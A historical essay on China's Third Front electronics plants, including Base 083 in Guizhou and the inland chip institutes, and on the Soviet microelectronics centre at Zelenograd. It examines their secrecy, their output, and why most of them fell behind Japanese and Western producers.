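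Some of the damage appears in the accounts of the central government's electronics enterprises. In 1965 they took an average of 248 days to turn their working capital, the money tied up in materials and stock, back into cash. By 1968 they took 712 days, so each yuan supported only about a third as much business. The Cultural Revolution, then at its height, must explain part of this. But the figure was still 700 days in 1973, when the worst of the disorder was over and most of the new plants had been running for some time.

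These transfers were also a security problem. Anyone who knew the Beijing Tube Factory well would have noticed 800 people and 300 machines leaving, and their former colleagues presumably had some idea where they had gone. The factories' names were also a clue, as the name Arzamas-60 had been. All the factories in the table have *guang*, meaning light, in their names, and so did the chip plant at Duyun, Fengguang. An outsider who came across a few of them might have guessed that they were related.

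### Secrecy in daily life

Workers were not supposed to tell even their families where their factory was. Letters from outside went to a post office box number, as they did for Soviet post-box enterprises. The factories also had code numbers, which hid what they made. The Fourth Ministry's plants in Beijing and Chengdu had code numbers too, so having one did not mark a factory as part of a secret programme in the mountains. Recent books and exhibitions nonetheless treat the numbers as a mysterious feature of the Third Front.

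Some of the retirees told Kendall that all this was rather superficial. One man claimed everybody soon knew where the factories were and what they made. He added that a report about an electronics base in Guizhou had come out in Japan while his factory was still being built.

There is good reason to believe him about local knowledge. Some early workers lodged in village houses because the factories had not finished building their own, and they went to the local markets on their day off. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, the base helped turn a cork factory in Kaili's prefecture into a maker of the standard fasteners the new plants needed, and that factory's managers must have known a fair amount about their customers. Meanwhile, trainees were travelling between Guizhou and half a dozen institutions in Beijing, Nanjing, Tianjin and Chengdu.

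Political vetting was supposed to keep unreliable people out, but it could fail. A man whom Kendall calls Old Wang came to the base in 1966 as a migrant building worker and later applied for a permanent job. His family was very poor but had the wrong political background, so he lied about that background and got the job.

The Japanese report is much weaker evidence. It rests on the word of one unnamed worker, speaking informally about fifty years later. Kendall gives no title, date or publisher for the report and does not say how the man heard of it. A Guizhou factory worker is unlikely to have read the Japanese press in the late 1960s. He may have heard a rumour or a warning from a security officer, or he may have learned of the report decades later and misremembered when. The retirees also tended to play down everything about the Third Front, including its secrecy. But Kendall thinks casual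 conversation produced fewer stock phrases than formal interviews do, and the detail is an odd one to invent.

Some of the equipment sent to Duyun was Japanese, and its makers may have wondered where it had gone, which could have led to such a report. This is a guess, as nothing in Kendall's account connects the two. If the report existed, its readers may have learned only that the base existed, which province it was in and roughly what it made, and not which valleys it was in, how many transistors it produced or how many of those worked.

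The secrecy rules had a lasting effect on the people who lived under them. In Kaili in 2015, a descendant of Base 083 workers joked that the police would have been after Kendall in the 1970s for asking such questions. Another contact warned him that the old workers might take him for a spy. The retirees he knew considered the products the most secret thing about the factories. Yet by the 1980s newspapers were advertising those products. In 1985 the *People's Daily* described the location and products of the Hualian Factory, number 851, and in 1988 the provincial paper printed another Base 083 factory's address and telephone number. These articles rarely mentioned the Third Front. Kendall attributes this to embarrassment, since the programme by then had a reputation for waste.

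### Yaguang, a secret factory in a city

In 1964 the leadership ordered that Third Front projects be kept out of Chengdu and other existing industrial centres. Late that year the Fourth Ministry's Guoguang Factory was assigned to set up Yaguang. The new plant was built beside Guoguang on Construction Avenue, in Chengdu's main industrial district. Like the plants in the valleys, it had a code number, 970, but it was near other plants in the same industry and in the same part of the city as the university where a Yongguang recruit later studied.

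Yaguang seems to have gained a good deal from this. Yongguang received its first recruits in 1966, which suggests that Yaguang could help found another factory within about two years of starting. Yongguang needed around four years to begin production. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Cultural Revolution hit Yongguang during construction, while Yaguang had a year or more of calm first. Still, Yaguang did not have to build its own road or wait for a railway.

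An air raid on Chengdu could have destroyed Yaguang and Guoguang together, which the order was meant to prevent. But a city plant may go unnoticed more easily, because one more workshop in an industrial district attracts less attention than a road, a power line and several hundred newcomers in a valley that had only farms before. A city plant also has more neighbours who might talk, however. None of the retirees' recollections shows which kind of plant foreigners found harder to identify.

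### Bankruptcy and the move to Guiyang

When the reforms of the 1980s left factories to cover their own losses, Base 083 at first had some success with civilian goods. Hualian used imported technology to make the inner parts of tape recorders, and Yuguang set up a glass bottle plant with a glassworks in Kaili.

But the best-qualified people were going home. Old Liu, a retiree, told Kendall that the educated staff at his factory had come willingly, found life hard, and used their connections to return to the cities once the reforms allowed it. Local recruits like him had no qualifications and had to stay. The factories had spent years training these recruits, but by the 1990s they had lost much of the expertise that their parent factories had given up to them.

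Most of the factories went bankrupt. The Long March Factory failed around the turn of the century even though it had a site close to town, so remoteness was not the only problem. By the early 2010s only one Third Front factory was still operating in Kaili. In 2013 the city opened a small park beside the ruins of Factory 210 to commemorate the programme. When Kendall returned in 2018, the park was overgrown and a block of luxury flats had replaced the ruins.

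Base 083's headquarters moved to the suburbs of Guiyang in the 1990s and became the China Zhenhua Electronics Corporation. Six factories moved with it, along with part of Fengguang. Planners there built the six plants next to each other, with shared housing nearby. Yongguang is one of the factories that survived. A Chinese stockbroker's report on Zhenhua Technology, a listed company that grew out of the base, lists it among the subsidiaries that make the group's electronic components, largely for military customers.

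## The inland semiconductor plants and what they produced

In 1965, when the Fourth Ministry began planning its interior plants, Chinese semiconductor engineers were only a few years behind the leaders in the field. Jack Kilby of the American company Texas Instruments had shown the first working chip in 1958. An institute in Hebei and a factory in Shanghai each made a simple chip in 1965, and China produced more semiconductor devices than vacuum tubes that year. *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (VerWey, 2019) cites a judgement that Japan's industry was then no more sophisticated than China's, and that Taiwan and South Korea were well behind. In 1977 a leading Chinese physicist told the country's leaders that a single Japanese factory produced many times more than all of China.

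China built the interior plants during those twelve years. Many, like Yongguang, made discrete devices or other parts, but a few sites made or developed chips. Some of these chip sites did far better than others, and comparing them helps in judging how much of the industry's failure came from hiding it in the mountains.

### Chip factories in the interior

The government concentrated chipmaking in Beijing and Shanghai, but Wu and Qian also name plants in the interior. The ministry built Fengguang, at Duyun, as a new factory within Base 083. Tianguang, at Tianshui in the north-western province of Gansu, made discrete devices before the ministry converted it to chips. A third plant, Xinguang, stood in a valley in Qingchuan county in northern Sichuan, almost cut off from transport and on the Longmenshan fault zone. An earthquake on this fault zone in 2008 killed thousands of people in Qingchuan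 county alone. Chipmakers normally avoid sites prone to shaking because they have to line up each mask with the pattern beneath it to within a few thousandths of a millimetre.

Wu and Qian give no output figures for these three factories and name no weapon or computer that used their products. They say that plants of this kind fell far short of expectations in quality and volume, and that after 1976 most broke up, merged or changed business. Part of Fengguang moved to Guiyang, according to Kendall. Either low output or military secrecy could explain the missing figures. But Wu and Qian used an official yearbook and an official history of the industry, and they are proud of its achievements, so they would probably have mentioned a notable chip if one of these factories had produced it.

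The most successful survivor began as the Yonghong factory, number 749, which the state set up in 1969 to make chips in Qin'an county, near Tianshui. The factory moved into Tianshui in 1994. Its successor, Huatian Technology, had 26,427 employees and sales of 11.3 billion yuan (about $1.6 billion) in 2023, according to Wikiwand's *Huatian Technology*.

Huatian now packages and tests chips, which is the last stage of chipmaking. Its annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), warns investors about growing competition in this business. VerWey cites an industry estimate that packaging and testing add about a tenth of a chip's value, with design and wafer manufacturing splitting the rest equally. This stage suits a remote city better than the earlier ones because packaging tolerates more dust and chips cost little to transport. A company of this size is still a considerable success for one of China's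 poorer provinces, and the local industry remains ambitious. In July 2021 the trade newspaper *China Electronics News* (中国电子报) reported a plan to spend 10 billion yuan on a semiconductor park in Tianshui. But Huatian grew large only after the factory had left its original county and China had opened its economy.

### The institute at Yongchuan

The interior's most impressive chip work came from the Sichuan Solid State Circuits Research Institute, a laboratory that the government founded in 1968 at Yongchuan, a county town west of Chongqing. It was China's first institute devoted to chips, and two other military electronics institutes settled in the same town. Zhang (张, 2023), writing in the *Chongqing Daily*, quotes an engineer from the Sichuan institute's successor who says that China's first large-scale integrated circuit (usually defined as a chip with a thousand or more components) came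 from there. The engineer has an interest in saying so and gives no date.

Wu and Qian's list of the institute's projects after the Cultural Revolution makes his claim believable. It includes circuits for a four-bit microprocessor, a memory chip holding about 4,000 bits, and the DJS-062 microcomputer. American companies had sold four-bit microprocessors since 1971 and memory chips of that size since about 1974. The institute was therefore at least two or three years behind on memory and at least five on processors, a small gap compared with the one in factory output.

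The inland Yongchuan institute had expertise that the coast lacked. In 1976 the state put 49 million yuan into the Dongguang factory in Beijing for a 5,000-square-metre clean workshop and a production line assembled from separately imported machines. Dongguang was one of the two strongest chip factories in the country, but it needed Yongchuan's help to build the workshop and the production line.

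Prototypes like these did not lead to large numbers of chips. VerWey explains that state laboratories did the research and state factories did the manufacturing, rarely in the same place, so new technology was slow to reach production. Engineers at Yongchuan could make a few working samples of a difficult chip, but a factory elsewhere then had to reproduce their furnace settings, chemicals and working practices with different people and machines.

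In 1993 the three institutes left Yongchuan for Nanping, an urban district of Chongqing. Their successor now makes specialised chips, including radio chips for China's Beidou navigation satellites. In 2022 it helped produce a chip that lets ordinary smartphones send short text messages through those satellites from places without a mobile signal.

### Computers for missiles

The inland 771 Institute designed, developed and assembled the onboard computer for the DF-5, an intercontinental missile that could reach the United States and that the army deployed in the early 1980s. It also built the 156 Computer, which controlled the Long March 2 space rocket. The institute grew out of Project 156, which began in 1965 when a special committee of the Communist Party leadership told the Chinese Academy of Sciences to develop a guidance computer for long-range missiles. The project office drew on several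 of the academy's institutes. *Chinese Nuclear Missile Guidance Systems* (Lee and Boyle, 2020) traces how the office became the 771 Institute, which was once called the Lishan Microelectronics Institute after a mountain outside Xi'an.

The institute could do this even though the industry as a whole was failing, because missiles need very few chips. If a guidance computer used 200 chips, the dirtier plant in the earlier example, which got only 7 working chips from each wafer, could have supplied one computer from about 30 wafers. Testers would also have had to reject the unreliable chips, and the rest would have been too expensive for makers of radios and televisions, but a government that wants a small missile force can pay for them.

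The 771 Institute also had advantages that a plant like Xinguang lacked. It was near a large city with universities and factories, it had the support of the academy's scientists, and the leadership badly wanted its product. When military orders shrank in the 1980s, the institute set up a commercial company that became ZTE, now one of China's largest makers of telecommunications equipment. ZTE's founder, Hou Weigui, had been an engineer at the institute.

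In 2020 the institute had about 5,000 employees and reported a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month. Its wafers were small, and its finest production process was 0.35 micrometres, which the leading companies had reached in the mid-1990s. Lee and Boyle regard this manufacturing weakness as a vulnerability in China's military supply chain. The weakness may matter less than they suggest, because a guidance computer does not need the smallest transistors, and a single particle of radiation is generally less likely to disrupt larger ones.

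### Two thousand new enterprises

Most of China's electronics industry looked nothing like these institutes. Wu and Qian take the following numbers of enterprises from the official yearbook:

| | 1965 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| Run by the central government | 92 | 172 |
| Run by local governments | 369 | 2,359 |
| Total | 461 | 2,531 |

Local governments ran 1,990 of the 2,070 additional enterprises, or 96 per cent. The other 80 were the central government's entire expansion, in the mountains and elsewhere. Some of the local plants belonged to the Small Third Front, the provincial bases that Mao had asked for, but many were town workshops with no military purpose. The figures also cover the whole electronics industry, and most of these enterprises never made chips.

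One workshop of this kind was the Xicheng District Semiconductor Device Factory in Beijing. In the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Chinese Semiconductors under the Cultural Revolution*, a man who travelled to China about 20 times from 1965 onward describes a visit there in the 1970s. Its 60 workers were housewives who had made household chimneys or spinning machines before switching to silicon crystals, transistors and diodes during a mass campaign to spread electronics. He heard that they attended classes at Tsinghua University before work to learn the basics. He admired their spirit more than their results, and other people joked that they were trying to make ducks fly.

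Figures from Shandong, a coastal province, give an idea of how little such places made. *山东省集成电路年产量表*, a table in the province's historical archive, shows annual chip output rising from 800 in 1972 to 28,100 in 1975, 495,300 in 1976 and 1.6 million in 1977. By 1983 it had fallen to 124,800. The rise is so sudden that part of it may be exaggeration or chips that did not work. A companion table on the province's main producers lists 1.8 million chips from 1978 to 1988 for the Qingdao Semiconductor Research Institute, in a large port city that was neither hidden nor remote.

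### Wang Shouwu's comparison

In August 1977 Deng Xiaoping, newly back in power, called a forum of scientists and educators. He wanted to hear their opinions because he had volunteered to take charge of their field, as he explained in *Some Comments On Work In Science and Education* (1977). In May, he had already said in remarks published as *Respect Knowledge, Respect Trained Personnel* (1977) that China was fully 20 years behind the developed countries in science, technology and education.

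Wang Shouwu, who had led the Academy of Sciences' first semiconductor research group, gave the forum an example. China had more than 600 semiconductor factories, he said, and the chips they made in a year came to less than a tenth of what one Japanese factory of 2,000 workers made in a month. If C is China's output in a year and J is the Japanese factory's output in a month, then

C < J ÷ 10, so 12 × J > 120 × C

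The Japanese factory made more than 120 times as many chips in a year as all of China. It made more than 72,000 times as many as the average Chinese factory, but that ratio means little because most of the 600 made diodes and transistors, not chips. VerWey says that only about 40 factories made semiconductors in the 1970s, and that most of these did not make chips either. He presumably leaves out workshops like the one in Xicheng.

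Wu and Qian give no source for Wang's comparison, and Shandong's figures give some reason to doubt it. The latest full year Wang could have known about was 1976. If Shandong alone made 495,300 chips that year, the Japanese factory must have made more than 5 million a month, which is possible. But Shandong was not a leading producer. If it made a tenth of China's chips, the factory must have made about 50 million a month, or 25,000 per worker, which is hard to believe. The same assumption applied to Shandong's 1975 figure gives a reasonable 2.8 million a month. Wang may have been using older data or counting only chips of usable quality, or the story may have been exaggerated as it was retold. His ratio is best treated as a rough indication. Even if he exaggerated tenfold, the Japanese factory was making twelve times as many chips as all of China.

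Japanese companies were pulling ahead quickly at that time. From the mid-1970s they automated production, especially attaching wires to finished chips, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Japanese semiconductor manufacturers strongly promote automated production*. Doing this work by hand had limited speed and consistency. The companies also took great care over yield. Feng Zhaokui (冯昭奎), in *我亲历日本芯片业发展的启示与教训*, recalls visiting factories on the island of Kyushu in 1984 that put each chip through more than 200 steps, any one of which could ruin it. If each of 200 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, 13 per cent of the chips survive, compared with 82 per cent if each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time.

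Feng also noticed that women on the Japanese production lines met to discuss how to prevent contamination and what caused rejects, and that some of them had only a middle-school education. Most of the local recruits at Base 083 had the same level of schooling, so schooling alone cannot explain why the Chinese plants did so badly. The Japanese workers worked with experienced engineers, good machines and reliable materials.

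### Wuxi and the Toshiba line

China's first large chip factory was Factory 742, also called the Jiangnan Radio Equipment Factory, in Wuxi, near Shanghai. Between 1980 and 1982, it bought a complete production line from the Japanese company Toshiba for $66 million. The line could process 10,000 three-inch wafers a month and was meant to produce 26 million chips a year, or about 217 working chips per wafer, all for television sets. Dai Hui (戴), an industry veteran who visited the site in 2024, has collected the factory's history.

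The equipment did not work well at first and yields were poor, even though more than 150 Japanese specialists had come to Wuxi from April 1980. Yu Xiekang, a former manager of the chip plant, remembered that for some time it could not reach its planned output, although television makers were desperate for chips. After two or three years of improvements, it exceeded the plan. In 1987 it made 30 million of the just under 80 million chips produced in the whole country.

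On that year's figures, Wuxi needed only about three weeks to make as many chips as the Qingdao institute made in eleven years.

The Wuxi factory's purchase included equipment for packaging, testing and making very pure water, as well as the machines that processed wafers. A plant in a Guizhou valley had to find or make such equipment itself. Wuxi also had a ready market. Chinese television sets of the 1970s used separate transistors and usually developed a fault within three years, so their makers had good reason to want better parts.

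By 1985 state factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines for 1.3 billion yuan, but according to VerWey only Wuxi met its output targets. Officials then cut the number of enterprises they supported from more than 30 to 5.

### How much dispersal explains

The chip factories of Beijing and Shanghai are a useful comparison because they worked under the same planners, embargo and political campaigns as the inland plants, but in big cities. Wang's comparison includes the output of the industry's leaders, Dongguang and Shanghai's Radio Factory No. 19. Even if the interior plants had produced nothing, and building them on the coast would have made China's total ten times larger, the Japanese factory would still have been ahead by more than 12 to 1. Even in the mid-1980s, an American researcher whom VerWey cites found a Shanghai factory making chips that were 10 to 15 years out of date,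 with yields as low as 20 to 40 per cent.

This comparison understates the harm, because the Third Front also weakened the coastal factories. The Beijing Tube Factory lost staff to the interior, so it had fewer people to send to Dongguang. Nobody knows how well Dongguang would have done with the engineers who went to Guizhou.

Working capital in the central government's electronics enterprises took almost three times as long to turn over in 1968 as in 1965. Yongguang and most of its neighbours were still under construction during this slowdown, so faulty products from the valleys cannot explain much of it. The political disorder and the disruption of moving factories are likelier causes. Wu and Qian also point out that electronics grew more slowly in nine Third Front provinces from 1971 to 1975 than in the previous five years, although the number of enterprises had soared. This is weak evidence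 of failure, because industries that start from almost nothing grow very fast at first and then slow down.

The Cultural Revolution cut off the supply of engineers. The ministry's colleges and technical schools took no new students in the late 1960s, and several became factories. Dongguang had been a radio school. Between 1966 and 1976, education received about 0.5 per cent of construction spending in the electronics industry. Many factories also closed their training courses after critics accused the teachers and students of caring more about expertise than politics. A plant that made transistors by hand could manage for some years with its existing staff, but chips were changing so quickly that a decade without new engineers was disastrous for factories making them, regardless of location.

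The embargo's effect is harder to assess. It was in force before 1965, when Chinese engineers were keeping up well, so it did not make progress impossible. Chipmaking later depended more on specialised machines, which China could not easily buy or copy, so the restrictions would have done more harm each year. Wuxi's success after 1980 shows how much a complete foreign line could help. The failure of 23 other imported lines suggests that access to equipment was not enough, although some of them may have been bad purchases.

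Wu and Qian give the lack of a civilian market as the main cause. The armed forces wanted reliability above all, and discrete transistors were then more robust than chips. In Japan and the West, by contrast, companies sold chips for consumer goods and used the profits to develop better ones. This explains the difference in volume well, but military demand does not always favour old technology. American missile and space programmes bought most of the first chips in the early 1960s, and their orders helped manufacturers cut prices. China's military orders were much smaller, and planners divided the work among too many producers for any to learn as fast as the American manufacturers had.

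Central planning could also keep a well-located institute working on the wrong materials. The government had assigned research on germanium and similar materials to an institute in Nanjing, a large city near the coast. Planners kept giving it the same kind of work after silicon became the standard material, and it changed direction only at the end of the 1980s.

Dispersal was therefore probably a secondary cause of the national failure, though a serious problem for the remote plants. Its effects are also hard to separate from those of politics. Hu found that political leaders overruled the technical staff in choosing the site for Factory 4504. Officials who did that were unlikely to take engineers' advice on clean rooms either. Dispersal did the most damage at plants like Xinguang, which was isolated, had a difficult product to make and got little outside help. It did the least at the 771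 Institute, which was close to Xi'an and needed to make only small quantities.

Scientists often wanted to leave. In 1983 a computing institute moved to Wuxi from the mountains of Shifang in Sichuan, and it later designed the processor for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. The Yongchuan institute had opened a branch in Wuxi. In 1989 the branch merged with Factory 742 to form the Huajing company, and the branch's chief engineer, Xu Juyan, took the same post at Huajing. Huajing's research laboratory became a separate institute. In 2022 its state owner combined it with the three institutes from Yongchuan in a single group headquartered in Chongqing.

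## Zelenograd: the Soviet chip city near Moscow

The Soviet Union concentrated its chip research in one town while China was scattering its electronics plants. Zelenograd stood in a pine forest about 40 kilometres from the centre of Moscow, on the main highway and railway to Leningrad. The site offered no protection from bombers, but it avoided most of the Guizhou plants' problems with roads, suppliers and reluctant staff. Although the city was supposedly closed, Soviet magazines praised it and Western shops sold one of its products.

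### A town without an industry

In March 1958 the Soviet government ordered Zelenograd built as a model satellite town for overcrowded Moscow. The town planner Vysokovskii (1995), in *Stillborn Environments*, traces its early design to Harlow, a new town outside London. Igor Rozhin, Zelenograd's first chief architect, had visited Harlow and liked its small apartment blocks among the trees. He gave Zelenograd four-storey blocks, lower than the surrounding pines.

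Zelenograd's planners initially gave little thought to industry. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Alexander Shokin* (2013), the son of the minister who later took over the town remembered plans for a ball-bearing works and something like a sewing factory. After three years of building, the town had pipes, a water supply and its first housing district, but according to Rozhin no enterprise wanted to move there.

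The minister Alexander Shokin became head of a new State Committee for Electronic Technology in March 1961 and ran the electronics industry for almost 25 years. He wanted a national centre for microelectronics and needed the support of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Boris Malashevich, a veteran of the Zelenograd industry, has collected several stories about how Shokin won him over. *Старт отечественной микроэлектроники* (2023), Malashevich's account of the start of Soviet microelectronics, sets one of them during a break in a meeting of the Presidium, the party's top body. In this account, Shokin promised that a television would one day fit into a cigarette box. Khrushchev told him he was lying, but was the only member who did not oppose the idea.

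Rozhin recalled warning Khrushchev at an exhibition of building plans that the town might become a dormitory town. Khrushchev asked whether he had thought about electronics. About ten days later Shokin's office called to say the minister wanted to talk to him, and soon the two men were walking across the site with their jackets off, through a field of oats and cornflowers. Malashevich uses Moscow temperature records to date this walk to late April 1961, though *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, an earlier article he wrote with Denis Malashevich, puts the exhibition in March 1962. Cornflowers do not bloom around Moscow until summer, so either the April date or Rozhin's memory must be wrong.

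On 4 May 1962, Khrushchev was in Leningrad for a meeting on warships. Shokin arranged for him to stop at KB-2, a small design bureau under the electronics committee, and rehearsed the visit there the day before. The bureau showed Khrushchev a desktop computer and a tiny radio. According to Shokin's son, someone put the radio in Khrushchev's ear, and it impressed him most. Khrushchev approved a draft decree during the visit, and the party and government issued it on 8 August as number 831-353.

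### What the decree ordered

The government had still not published the decree when the Computer History Museum interviewed Shokin's son in 2012. The best substitute is a handwritten summary of the order that Shokin's committee issued three weeks after the decree to put it into effect. Fyodor Lukin, the first director of the Center of Microelectronics, wrote the summary, and his son gave it to Malashevich. It leaves out the secret clauses.

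The decree called for five research institutes in the town, a university for 2,500 students, and branches in Leningrad, Kiev, Riga, Vilnius and Minsk. It set aside 40 million roubles for investment and set a target of 18,000 staff for the Center by 1966. It cancelled an earlier plan to move Moscow factories to the town and banned new industry there unless it served microelectronics or met residents' needs. It also ordered the trade ministry to buy equipment abroad, but the Western embargo made this the hardest part of the decree to carry out.

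China and the Soviet Union found staff in different ways. The Beijing Tube Factory had to send away some 800 workers at once, whereas the Soviet decree let the Center and its branches pick only 100 specialists from existing enterprises in 1963 and 1964. The decree relied mainly on young newcomers, providing for 1,000 engineers and 800 technicians over three years. Its secret clauses may have added others.

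A job at the Center also came with a flat and Moscow registration. People wanted both, because housing was desperately short and the authorities strictly limited who could register as a resident of Moscow. The decree promised 420,000 square metres of housing by 1966, enough for about 46,700 people at the Moscow standard of 9 square metres each. The Center could choose among applicants, whereas recruits to Base 083 had begged their leaders to send them home.

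### One town for nearly every step

Shokin's plan was to put everything needed to develop a chip within one town. Most of the research institutes had a pilot plant, which made small batches of whatever the institute designed. Malashevich and Malashevich give the following dates and pairings:

| Founded | Institute | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Microdevices | Komponent |
| 1962 | Precision machine building | Elion |
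| 1963 | Precision technology | Angstrem |
| 1963 | Materials science | Elma |
| 1964 | Molecular electronics | Mikron |
| 1964 | Physical problems | None listed |
| 1965 | Moscow Institute of Electronic Technology (the university) | Proton, from 1972 |
| 1969 | Specialised computer centre | Logika, from 1975 |

Angstrem and Mikron made circuits, Elma made special materials, and Elion made production and test equipment. An engineer at Mikron who suspected a bad batch of material could visit the people who had made it. By 1966, Elma was supplying 15 kinds of material and Elion 20 types of equipment.

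The first institutes set up in schools before their own buildings were ready, and the decree gave the committee temporary use of a newly finished boarding school. I. N. Bukreev, the first director of the microdevices institute, sent staff to KB-2 in Leningrad for training. In 1963 KB-2 also gave him four machines for depositing thin films in a vacuum. He estimated that without them the institute would have lost two or three years waiting for Zelenograd's own equipment makers.

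Zelenograd was never quite self-sufficient. Shokin's son considered the equipment bureau in Minsk, about 700 kilometres from the Soviet Union's main chip laboratories, the most successful of the organisations that the decree created. The bureau later became known for making wafer steppers, which project a circuit pattern onto a wafer section by section and are among the most demanding machines in the industry.

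Mass production was also supposed to happen elsewhere. Once a pilot plant had a chip working, it was to hand the design and process to a large factory in a city such as Kiev, Riga, Voronezh or Minsk. Zelenograd's pilot plants narrowed the distance between laboratory and factory that had hampered China, but a distant factory still had to reproduce the process with its own people and machines. The large factories also lacked capacity, so the ministry made the pilot plants take on mass production. Malashevich and Malashevich think this left the pilot plants too little room to develop new processes, and call it the start of a fatal decline.

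By early 1971 about 12,800 people worked at the Center in Zelenograd, nearly 30 per cent fewer than the target for 1966. The real shortfall may be smaller, because the target may have included staff at the branches. In 1976 the government turned the Center into a larger association of 39 enterprises in several cities, with almost 80,000 staff. Many of them worked outside Zelenograd, so this sixfold increase is a poor measure of the city's own growth.

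### The dispute over Staros and Berg

The director of KB-2 was known as Filipp Staros and his chief engineer as Iozef Berg. They were really Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, American communists who had belonged to the same party cell as Julius Rosenberg, whom the United States executed for espionage in 1953. Both vanished in 1950, worked in Czechoslovakia and reached Leningrad by early 1956. Outsiders did not identify them until the 1980s.

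Steven Usdin's biography of the two men treats them as the founders of Zelenograd and gives the town a chapter, *Zelenograd, the Soviet Silicon Valley, 1962–1965*. The Computer History Museum (2005), announcing a talk by Usdin, summarized his account as saying that the two Americans built the city with Khrushchev's support. Usdin was close to Barr, interviewed him at length and used declassified intelligence files.

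Soviet émigrés made an earlier version of this case. In *The American connection to Soviet microelectronics* (1985), Kuchment quotes Eric Firdman, who had worked for Staros. Firdman said that Staros and a group of five to ten people planned the whole Center and modeled it on the laboratories of American companies such as IBM and Texas Instruments.

Zelenograd's veterans disagree, some of them angrily. V. S. Sergeev, who directed the precision technology institute, said the Americans had no technical influence. Bukreev recalled fitting out an office for Staros, who used it three or four times. Malashevich and Malashevich add that Staros, then known as Sarant, stopped working as an electrical engineer in 1946, before the invention of the transistor, and left the United States eight years before anyone made a chip. This argument is weak because none of the Soviet pioneers had earlier experience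 of chips either, and Staros, like them, followed the field through American journals.

Each side had reasons to exaggerate. Barr was describing his own career, the émigrés were describing the career of a boss they admired, and the veterans were defending their own work. The dates in Firdman's story are also in doubt. Kuchment writes that Firdman arrived at the bureau in 1964, two years after the decree. But Malashevich prints a photograph, taken shortly before Khrushchev's visit in 1962, that shows a G. R. Firdman behind Shokin and Staros. If this is the same man, as seems likely, Kuchment's date is wrong and Firdman was there during the planning.

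Malashevich's account has moved somewhat closer to the émigrés'. His article with Denis Malashevich says that Shokin presented the draft decree to Khrushchev in Leningrad, while the 2023 paper says that Staros did, as host of the visit. The 2023 paper also names Staros, Berg and several of their staff, including Firdman, among those who prepared the decree and the plan for the Center, but still describes Shokin as author, director and conductor of the whole campaign.

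KB-1, a Moscow bureau that designed missile defences, is a third possible source of the idea for the centre. It set up the first Soviet microelectronics laboratory in 1960 under Andrei Kolosov. Former employees told Shokin's son that KB-1 had originally wanted the new town for itself, and he thought it gave up because the task was too big. He did not know who first proposed a national centre but allowed that it might have been the Americans, who had written to Khrushchev about electronics. He suspected, though, that others, including his father, had told them to write.

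In February 1963 the committee made Lukin, who had been KB-1's chief engineer, director of the Center. Staros became his deputy for science but kept his job in Leningrad and rarely came to Zelenograd. The veterans say he was offended at not getting the top post. Kuchment's sources say he had to stay in Leningrad to defend his bureau against local party officials, who objected to a foreigner running a secret laboratory and hiring Jews and people outside the party. Both explanations may be true. In early October 1964 Staros wrote to Khrushchev to complain about the officials and about Shokin. Khrushchev fell from power a few days later, and the letter ended up with Shokin. Staros lost the Zelenograd post in 1964 according to the veterans, or early in 1965 according to Kuchment.

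The Americans probably helped plan the Center and were very useful in persuading Khrushchev to support it. Their bureau also trained the first institute's staff and supplied some of its first machines. But they had little to do with running the Center, and most of the institutes and plants developed under other people. The secrecy that once kept information from foreigners now hinders historians too, since they can't see the full decree, which might settle who proposed what. The state also hid Staros from the Soviet public, crediting his best-known computer to a "Comrade Filippov" until he won a State Prize in 1969.

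### Who could live there and who could visit

Zelenograd was not closed in the way that Arzamas-16 was, so Asia Times (2022) is misleading when it calls Zelenograd a closed city during the Cold War, though it is largely right that the city's work was classified. Malashevich may add to the confusion by listing Arzamas-16, Chelyabinsk-70 and the science town of Akademgorodok, near Novosibirsk, in one sentence as Zelenograd's predecessors. The first two were sealed weapons towns, but foreign delegations toured Akademgorodok in the 1960s.

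Residents of Zelenograd needed Moscow registration, and the city had to agree with the electronics committee on how it allocated flats. But Zelenograd was legally a district of Moscow, and registration was restricted throughout the capital. Vysokovskii estimates that 60 to 65 per cent of the first residents were Muscovites. Early settlers told him about a single overcrowded bus route and long ski trips into the forest from their front doors, and some skied to work. Nothing in his account suggests that the town had a perimeter fence or that Soviet visitors needed a permit.

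The press wrote so much about Zelenograd that leaving it off maps would have done little to hide it. The magazine *Yunost* (Youth) called it a little island of communism. Architecture journals discussed its housing districts and central square, and its designers won a State Prize in 1975. Residents had founded a local history museum by 1969, according to the Zelenograd Museum.

Foreigners faced much tighter rules. In July 1966 the Soviet foreign ministry sent embassies a new list of forbidden areas, which the CIA's *Soviet Restrictions on Travel by Foreigners* (1966) translates in full. The list barred foreigners from the Khimki and Solnechnogorsk districts, which surrounded Zelenograd. It did not mention Zelenograd, and the ban may not have formally covered the town because it was part of Moscow, but a foreigner could not have reached it without crossing one of the forbidden districts.

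This ban does not show that Zelenograd was unusually secret, because the same list closed 23 per cent of the Soviet Union, and the CIA counted about 50 closed cities among the 187 with more than 100,000 people. The agency's analysts could not explain some closures. The new list had closed a largely agricultural district west of Moscow where they noted few installations of interest, and they wondered whether officials had just wanted simpler boundaries. An outsider could therefore infer little about what a forbidden area contained, and by closing whole districts the ministry avoided pointing to any one town.

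The list still let foreigners pass close to Zelenograd. They could drive along the Leningrad Highway without stopping, or take the train from Moscow to Pskov through Kryukovo, Zelenograd's railway station. It also opened Dubna, a town north of Moscow with an international nuclear research institute, to foreign visitors, so the Soviet government was apparently more willing to let foreigners visit nuclear physicists than chip engineers.

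The institutes were more secretive than the town. Lukin lists them by number as well as name. The microdevices institute, for example, was number 335, and the materials institute was number 361. The Leningrad branch was a post-box enterprise, known as Post Office Box 155. Zelenograd's institutes probably had post-box numbers too, since the practice was general in military research. Like other Soviet enterprises, they presumably also had "first departments" to guard their papers. The university was more open because it had to attract school leavers, and the words "electronic technology" in its name revealed the town's speciality.

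Most of these barriers came down at the end of the Soviet period. Around 1990, newly elected members of the town council asked Vysokovskii to study Zelenograd. In 1991 his institute asked residents where they worked, and 28 per cent of them worked in electronics. The American interviewers who met Shokin's son in 2012 were due to visit Mikron the next day.

### The "Micro" radio

The Center's first well-known product was the "Micro" radio, which Bukreev's institute designed in the second half of 1963 from an idea that KB-2 had already shown to Khrushchev. The radio measured 43 by 30 by 7.5 millimetres and played through an earpiece. Angstrem began making it in 1964, and a factory in Minsk later took over production.

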